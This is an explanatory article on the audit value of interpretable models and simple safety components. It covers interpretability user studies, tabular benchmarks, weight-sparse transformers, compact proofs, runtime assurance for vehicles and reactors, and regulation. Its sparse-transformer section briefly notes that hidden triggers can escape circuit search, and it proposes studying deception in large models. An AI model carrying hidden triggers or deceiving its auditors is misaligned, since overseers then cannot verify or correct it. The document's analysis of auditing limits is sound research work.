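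Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed (comparisons, look-ups and arithmetic steps). Participants took longer when a model needed more operations, whichever of the three kinds it was, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. Some spent over half an hour on a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that people can follow only around 100 operations. But no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so they may have failed because of the type of model rather than its size.

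In their example tree, a path of five questions took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32, which is three per question plus two. At that rate, any path through the lender's million-leaf tree takes 62 operations, which a careful person might manage. The clinician's boosted model, with 200 trees, takes at least 2,800.

### Noticing that the output is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of fault-finding. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, presented either with its weights visible or as a black box. The predictions were the same for everyone except on one apartment,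 so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

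The last two apartments exposed a fault in the model, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It therefore prices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see this weight corrected the inflated price less than those whose model was a black box. For a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, participants who had no model gave better estimates than those who had a model.

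A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had almost the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. The fourth tested a possible explanation, that a display full of numbers distracts people from the case they are judging. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again led to worse corrections among people who saw no warning, but those who saw it made better corrections, with no significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

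These results come from members of the public doing one task with one kind of model. The researchers found the bathroom fault by reading the weights, and they used it to design the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor with time to search for faults is more like the researchers than like someone pricing one apartment after another. The study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on users to catch errors than against giving auditors a readable model.

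Newer experiments have not settled the question. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for rental bikes. Their average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with a black-box model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately faulty model of bicycle hire. It was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model in which each feature's contribution can be plotted as a curve. The researchers trained it on too little data, so some curves were implausible, including one that predicted more hires in strong winds. Participants knew the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, their average error was 99, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to pick the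 range of a feature where the model was most wrong, they were correct 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

People can find some faults in a readable model, though the participants missed two thirds of them in sessions that averaged 74 minutes. The experiment had no black-box group. Feedback during practice, or common sense about cycling in the wind, may explain part of the participants' success.

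### The case that readability costs nothing

If readable models predicted as well as others, even modest help with finding faults would be worth having. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns tables of data with meaningful features, such as age or income. On well-prepared data of this kind, Rudin writes, simple classifiers often perform about as well as neural networks, boosted trees or random forests.

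US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to predict reoffending. According to Rudin, a list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error, so a complex model may be less accurate in use than in a test with clean data.

Another example comes from Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But readable models let the team discuss the results with power engineers, whose comments helped expose problems in the data. Fixing these problems improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This evidence is a participant's account of one project, without a control group.

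### Why an accurate simple model may exist

The theoretical explanation starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models often have nearly the same error rate on a dataset. The Rashomon set contains all the models *h* in a class *H* that are almost as good as the best one:

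error(*h*) ≤ lowest error in *H* + θ,

where θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simple, accurate model must exist, even if no one has found it yet. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains the idea with a complicated polynomial. Suppose that every function within a certain distance of the polynomial is also accurate enough, and that a smoother, lower-degree polynomial lies within that distance. The lower-degree polynomial is then in the Rashomon set, and the developer can use it instead.

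*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why such sets may be large in practice. In a noisy problem, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, as when one borrower falls ill and another doesn't. Noise makes measured error rates vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. The analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are about as good as the best.

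For example, an error rate of 20%, measured on 1,000 loans, is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, while an error rate of 1% is uncertain by only 0.6 points. Many more models will therefore look equally good when the error rate is 20%.

The argument holds only if the data are noisy and the class of simple models can approximate the complex one. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks dominate in image recognition and language, which mostly lack this noise because a photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. The theory doesn't predict how much accuracy a simple model will lose on a particular table of data unless someone checks these conditions.

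The argument also fails for an auditor who wants a readable copy of somebody else's complex model. The copy has to match the model's decisions, which contain no noise because the same application always receives the same decision. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) therefore expects a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when people approximate an existing model, even if there is none when they predict the original outcomes. So a readable model helps most if the lender uses it to make decisions.

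Finding a good simple model can also take a lot of computing. Breiman's method for building decision trees chose one split at a time by rule of thumb. Modern programs search for the best small tree as a whole, and Rudin reports that they finish within seconds or minutes even on large datasets. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best when the task was to predict a number.

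### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Direct comparisons make it easier to judge how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The complex models they compete with have since become much stronger.

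In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They excluded duplicates, data made by a fixed formula and datasets where time or grouping matters. The training sets have 500 to 100,000 rows. TabArena gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons, and the rating of an untuned random forest is fixed at 1,000.

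Tabular foundation models now have the highest ratings. These neural networks are trained on many tables in advance and can then make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. *TabAbax* (November 2026) reports the following results. "Possible improvement" is the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. The two comparisons use different scales, so their Elo ratings can't be compared with each other.

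| Comparison | Model | Elo | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| TabArena | TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| TabArena | TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 1,577 | 13.0% |
| Separate comparison | TabPFN-2.6 (foundation model) | 1,174 | 19.9% |
| Separate comparison | CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 1,169 | 20.6% |
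| Separate comparison | Linear model (tuned and combined) | 949 | 31.0% |
| Separate comparison | Linear model (default settings) | 853 | 35.0% |

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, gives that model nearly the same TabArena rating, 1,866, and ranks a slower variant first.

The boosted trees' lead of 220 Elo points over the best linear model implies that they win about 78% of direct comparisons. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, but the last column suggests that the boosted trees' errors are typically about 13% smaller. For two-class tasks such as predicting default, TabArena measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If the linear model ranked 80% of pairs correctly, a 13% smaller error could mean the boosted trees ranked 82.6% correctly. Similarly, TabPFN-3.5 beats TabPFN-2.6 in about five comparisons out of six, but its errors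 are only around 6% smaller.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the same tables. Complex models win consistently, which contradicts Rudin's 2025 statement that neural networks hadn't made a dent in noisy problems "because they can't". But the margin may be small enough that a lender would give it up for a model its staff and regulator can read. That depends on the value of a correct decision, which Elo doesn't measure.

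The linear results probably overstate the loss from choosing a readable model. Rudin considers linear models too simple for most purposes, since they can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. Additive models such as EBMs can represent this shape because they give each feature a curve instead of a fixed weight. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. Erickson and colleagues treat EBMs as serious contenders in TabArena and linear regression only as a simple baseline. An auditor would have to inspect one curve for each of the lender's 20 features, plus any terms for pairs.

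*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. This limits what an auditor can conclude about the world from a single curve. But if the auditor objects to a curve, for example because the score drops suddenly at age 60, the lender may be able to replace the model without losing accuracy.

### Language models with few connections

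No additive model or small tree can write computer code. Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried to make a neural network readable by removing most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

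The idea is that a unit with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many units or mix several concepts together. The aim here is a network whose connections a person can trace. Xiao and colleagues also removed small weights, but they did so to help a verifier.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task on its own. It fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activity over the training data, so that those units carried no information about the specific example. The circuit had to give the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero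 weights connecting its units, and the readability score is the geometric mean of the sizes across the 20 tasks.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the point where the text ends. Removing a circuit's few units severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network could not easily replace it.

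The researchers also found a fault by reading a circuit, which is the kind of discovery auditors hope a readable model will allow. The model determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability.

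Interpreting each circuit took a researcher roughly a day, and the team did this for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. Each circuit describes the model's behaviour only on its own task. If a hidden trigger doesn't occur in that task's examples, nothing in the search favours keeping the units that respond to it. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit works as it appears to.

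Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones to train and run at the same performance. Training for certification lowers accuracy, whereas developers of sparse models can keep the performance by paying for more computing. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. They improved both performance and readability by enlarging the network while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed, but struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, describes the limits on size and computing as unresolved.

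One way to avoid this cost is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, rather than trying to explain everything a large model does.

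Two papers from July 2026 continue this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether single weights have a meaning that doesn't depend on a chosen task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights do in sparse models, but not in dense ones. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* proposes a different design that aims to reduce the extra computation required.

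### Shorter proofs from understanding

A person who understands how a model works may be able to prove something about it with much less computing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this saving on 151 very small transformers. Each has about 8,300 parameters, and its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models answered correctly for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible input sequences.

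The researchers first worked out how the model picks the largest of four numbers. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest dominates. It then copies that number to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

They then used this explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The simplest proof ignores the mechanism and runs the model on every sequence. A shorter proof relies on the model combining the numbers by a weighted average. If the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so the computer has far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with simplified versions and assume the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out.

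| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify the calculation further | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with shared terms treated separately | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first use of the mechanism cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter but lowered the proven accuracy by 25 points. The models were the same throughout, so the losses in proven accuracy came from weaker proofs.

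The last two rows differ in how they handle two parts of the calculation that depend on the same number. Taking the worst case of each part separately makes the bound loose, as in the two-ReLU lending network. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of that number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

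The strength of a proof also depends on the quality of the explanation behind it. Among proofs that relied on the same simplification, the proven accuracy was higher for models that fitted it more closely. An auditor could therefore use the strength of a proof to test whether an explanation is right, which is hard to do by reading alone.

Checking every sequence is practical for a model this small. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences to check, but the second proof would take only about six times as much work. An auditor who accepts a statistical guarantee doesn't need either proof, because about 18,400 random tests are again enough to give an estimate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The 95.3% bound doesn't rule out rare failures, because it leaves nearly 5% of sequences unproven, although the models actually fail on fewer than one in 1,000.

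Each simplification leaves out small, apparently random details, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately in a one-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless. Larger networks are harder still, because such errors could build up with each additional layer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, as ARC does in its work on calculating failure rates.

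Researchers have since found compact proofs for networks that do modular addition (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds in that work. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to extending the work to larger models.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers on image models to find a small circuit that provably agrees with the full model throughout a chosen region of inputs. This removes the need for a handwritten proof, but a person still has to interpret the circuit, and the guarantee covers only that region.

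## Simple components inside complex systems

Safety engineers often leave a complex controller as it is and put a much simpler component between it and the system it controls. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general approach, in which a mechanism checks each command from an unverified controller while the system runs and changes any that would be unsafe. In the best case, an auditor has to verify only this mechanism.

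### Why one simple part can be enough

The argument has three premises:

1. The simple component acts last, so every command passes through it.
2. Whatever the component receives, it passes on only commands from a safe set.
3. Any series of commands from that set is acceptable.

If all three are true, the whole system is safe whatever the complex part does.

Suppose a neural network proposes an hourly dose of a drug for a hospital patient, and doctors consider any dose up to 5 mg safe. A limiter between the network and the pump delivers

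dose = min(5, max(0, proposed dose)).

If the network proposes 3 mg, the patient receives 3 mg, but if it proposes 500 mg, the patient receives 5 mg. The formula alone proves that no dose ever exceeds 5 mg, so the auditor doesn't have to query the network. The proof still holds if the hospital replaces the network with one a thousand times larger. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change the controller.

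The third premise is easy to get wrong. A limit of 5 mg an hour allows 120 mg in a day, and perhaps no more than 40 mg is safe. The limiter then has to record each dose and deliver at most 40 mg minus the total of the previous 23 doses. It is still simple, but if the network outputs the maximum dose every hour, the allowance runs out in eight hours and the patient gets nothing for the next 16. If going without the drug is dangerous, a dose of zero isn't always safe, and no fixed range of doses is enough to guarantee safety.

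### Limits that change with the situation

For a moving vehicle, the safe commands depend on where it is and how fast it is going. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can save it. A state therefore counts as safe only if the system can stay out of trouble from there on. For a car that can brake at a rate *b* and is a distance *d* from the wall, the highest safe speed is

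√(2*bd*).

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at 10 metres per second or less. A limiter that starts full braking just before the car reaches this speed prevents a collision, whatever the main controller commands.

The Simplex architecture extends this idea to two complete controllers. The complex controller is in control while the system is well inside the region that a simpler, verified fallback controller can handle, and a switch hands control to the fallback before the system leaves that region. If nobody can write the region as a formula, a computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill or a holding circle. This check is only as accurate as the simulation's physical model.

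Even the fallback may not have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that accepts a new command only if it also has a checked sequence of fallback commands that leads to safety afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the last sequence that passed. Only the check has to be trustworthy, so neural networks can serve as both the main controller and the fallback. In a case study with groups of F-16 fighter jets, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

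F-16s already use a related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue shows that the idea can work in flight, but it doesn't establish a failure rate.

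In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, researchers call a mechanism of this kind a shield if it operates during training. The shield lets the controller explore without causing damage. Any guarantee applies to the controller and the shield together. If training doesn't penalise the actions that the shield corrects, nothing discourages the controller from proposing them, and it may be unsafe once the developer removes the shield.

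### Components that something else can overrule

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that a fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. An auditor who had verified only the separate device would have missed the problem, which was in the logic around it.

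Littlewood and Rushby also work out how much a simple backup is worth when it can act. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems assumes independence, which failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different number, the probability *p*_B that it contains any critical design fault at all. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails, which has probability *p*_A, and the simple one has a fault. Whether it has a fault was settled when engineers built it and doesn't depend on the demand that happens to arrive. If both numbers are known,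 then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If the primary system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a demand, and the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most one in a million. This holds even if a faulty backup fails every time the primary system does. The argument wouldn't work for a complex backup, because nobody would believe that it is probably free of faults.

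In practice, assessors have to estimate these numbers, and both systems may share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstanding in the requirements. If the shared causes have probability *C*, the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B,

where the other two numbers now leave out the shared causes. If *C* is one in 100,000, the total is about 11 in a million, and shared causes account for ten of the 11. Making the backup even simpler would hardly change this.

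Confidence in a simple component can also shorten its testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that if assessors are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours of operation without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A claim about the next 100,000 hours would therefore take 10,000 hours of testing. Without that prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's calculation supported only about *n* more hours. Assessors must first reach 95% confidence by analysing the design, which is easier when the component is simple.

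### Limits that depend on a learned reading of the world

A braking rule for self-driving cars is a good test of how much an auditor saves by verifying one part. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology. One sets the minimum gap between a car and the car in front:

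gap = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max).

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers during its response time *ρ* if it starts at speed *v*_r and accelerates at the highest rate, *a*. The third is the distance it then needs to stop when braking at *b*_min. The last is the stopping distance of the front car, which starts at *v*_f and brakes as hard as possible, at *b*_max. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, *ρ* is half a second, and *a*, *b*_min and *b*_max are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 55 metres.

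*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for these rules, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the rule as the switch in a Simplex architecture. The fallback starts to brake when the gap becomes too small.

Now suppose that a vision model measures the gap. If it overlooks a stationary lorry, the rule receives the information that the road is clear, and the car drives on. For each encounter with an obstacle,

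P(failure) ≤ P(the rule fails although the reading is correct) + P(dangerous misreading).

The proof reduces the first term to zero and doesn't change the second. A regulator who wants to exclude a failure rate of one in a million encounters needs about 3 million clean trials of the whole car. Once the rule is proved, the regulator still needs about as many clean trials of the vision model, so the proof only slightly reduces the work of the first audit.

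The proof reduces some of the testing. A misreading matters only if it changes what the car should do. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which the car can safely overlook. The proof also helps when the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that developers can test sensing on recorded data, but recordings can't fully test driving decisions because those decisions affect how other people drive. Without a proof, every change to the planning software would require new test drives, about 30 billion miles to demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours. With a proved rule, developers can change the rest of the planner and keep most of the evidence about sensing.

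Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also claim that redundant sensors reduce the data needed from a billion hours to about 100,000. The figure would be about right if the sensors' errors were independent. If each of two sensing systems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, independent errors coincide in the same hour only once in a billion hours, and showing that a system errs no more often than once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 hours without an error. But independence is again doubtful because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, some scenes are hard for every sensor.

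The fatal collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a rule can fail because of faulty perception. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established where she was heading, which is information that even a perfect braking rule needs.

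Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that rely on machine learning from those that don't. A drone that must stay within a certain part of the sky needs only conventional navigation to check its position and conventional guidance to turn it back, so engineers can give strong assurance for the complete system. Sometimes they can make this possible by changing the task. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception, but it can't go everywhere other buses go.

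The ACAS Xu networks from the verification competition, designed for unmanned aircraft, are an intermediate case because their five inputs are numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, rather than images. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety rules for a family of 45 networks. One rule is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Verifiers can now settle every such case in the competition, but their proofs assume that the five numbers are correct. Each proof also covers only a single piece of advice, while an encounter between two aircraft involves a series of them.

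Someone also has to specify the conditions in which the network must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) specifies them for PYCASX, another collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. Its description is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

Concept-bottleneck models have the same weakness in a less obvious form. In these models, a complex network scores a few concepts that people understand, and a simple, readable rule turns the scores into a decision. Suppose a lender's network reads bank statements and scores each applicant for "steady income" between 0 and 1, and the rule approves scores above 0.9. If the lender trains the network and the rule together on biased past decisions, the network may learn to give 0.91 to people with steady incomes in group A and 0.89 to equally qualified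 people in group B. The rule still looks harmless, even though the score now carries information about group membership as well as income, a problem researchers call leakage.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the hidden decimals but may reduce accuracy. The network can still wrongly answer "no" more often for group B. To find out, the auditor still has to test the complex part by comparing the network's answers with the applicants' true circumstances in each group.

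### When nobody can define what is acceptable

A simple component can enforce only what its designers can express as a simple condition. The lender could easily add a final check that refuses loans above a certain share of income. But a component that processes one application at a time can't detect a parity gap, because the gap exists only across many decisions.

Driving has similar problems. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services, often without any collision that a braking rule could have prevented. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes earlier safety filters for focusing on things like collisions and staying on the road. Its own filter also checks whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget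 after a command.

Designers may also pick a condition that only approximates what they care about. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 with a monitor that checked for faults in its data connections. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. In May 1997 the aircraft stalled and rolled faster than that. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

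### What a cautious fallback costs

Most fallbacks are safer if they take over earlier, but the system then gets less done. If a delivery robot averages 2 metres per second under its main controller and 0.5 under the fallback, a fallback that is active 40% of the time reduces the average to 1.4.

Conservative assumptions have a similar effect. If the engineers of the car near the wall can guarantee only a quarter of the assumed braking, its highest safe speed falls by half. In the gap rule, reducing the rear car's braking from 5 to 1 metre per second squared, as on ice, increases the gap from 55 to 440 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, with a proof for each. The car then has to recognise which category it is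 in, so safety again depends on perception.

In a Simplex architecture, the main controller can operate only in the region that engineers have certified for the fallback, which may be much smaller than the truly safe region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) gives a mobile robot several fallback controllers and switches safely between them to enlarge the region in which the main controller can operate. The robot stayed safe when faults were deliberately introduced. This approach recovers some performance but makes the fallback more complicated.

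A sensitive fallback can also restrict the main controller even when the fallback isn't active. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and is ready to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid this, the main system has to choose manoeuvres that won't trigger the emergency system, even if they are worse.

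Emergency shutdowns of nuclear power stations are disruptive and expensive, so the stations have a middle layer, called a limitation system, that steers the plant back towards normal operation before the shutdown system has to act. The limitation system doesn't need assurance as strong as the shutdown system's, since the shutdown system still provides the safety guarantee.

### What current rules require

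European aviation guidance, US banking guidance and the EU's AI Act all call for evidence in proportion to risk, and none requires a simple model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the assurance effort to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system, according to a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026). An AI tool may need no qualification of its own if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, which is close to the argument for a simple last component. The detailed rules are still drafts. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and consultation on the latest issue of its technical guidance closed on 12 August 2026. According to EASA's June announcement, that issue extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate without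 a human present.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* for US banks, replacing guidance from 2011. It lists complexity among the factors that increase a model's risk and recommends more rigorous testing for models that are more complex or more important to the bank. Using a simpler model can therefore reduce the testing expected of a bank, but one that decides on a large share of the bank's loans still deserves close scrutiny. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

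The US guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It therefore covers a logistic regression, however readable, but not a hard cap on loan size. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about such models.

The AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender's classifier would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, documentation, human oversight, suitable accuracy and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. A readable model may make some of these requirements easier to meet, but a developer can also use a complex model and supply evidence that it complies.

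These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these new dates in July, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being part of a regulated product isn't enough. A learned emergency brake would meet this description, but software that only makes the ride more comfortable would not.
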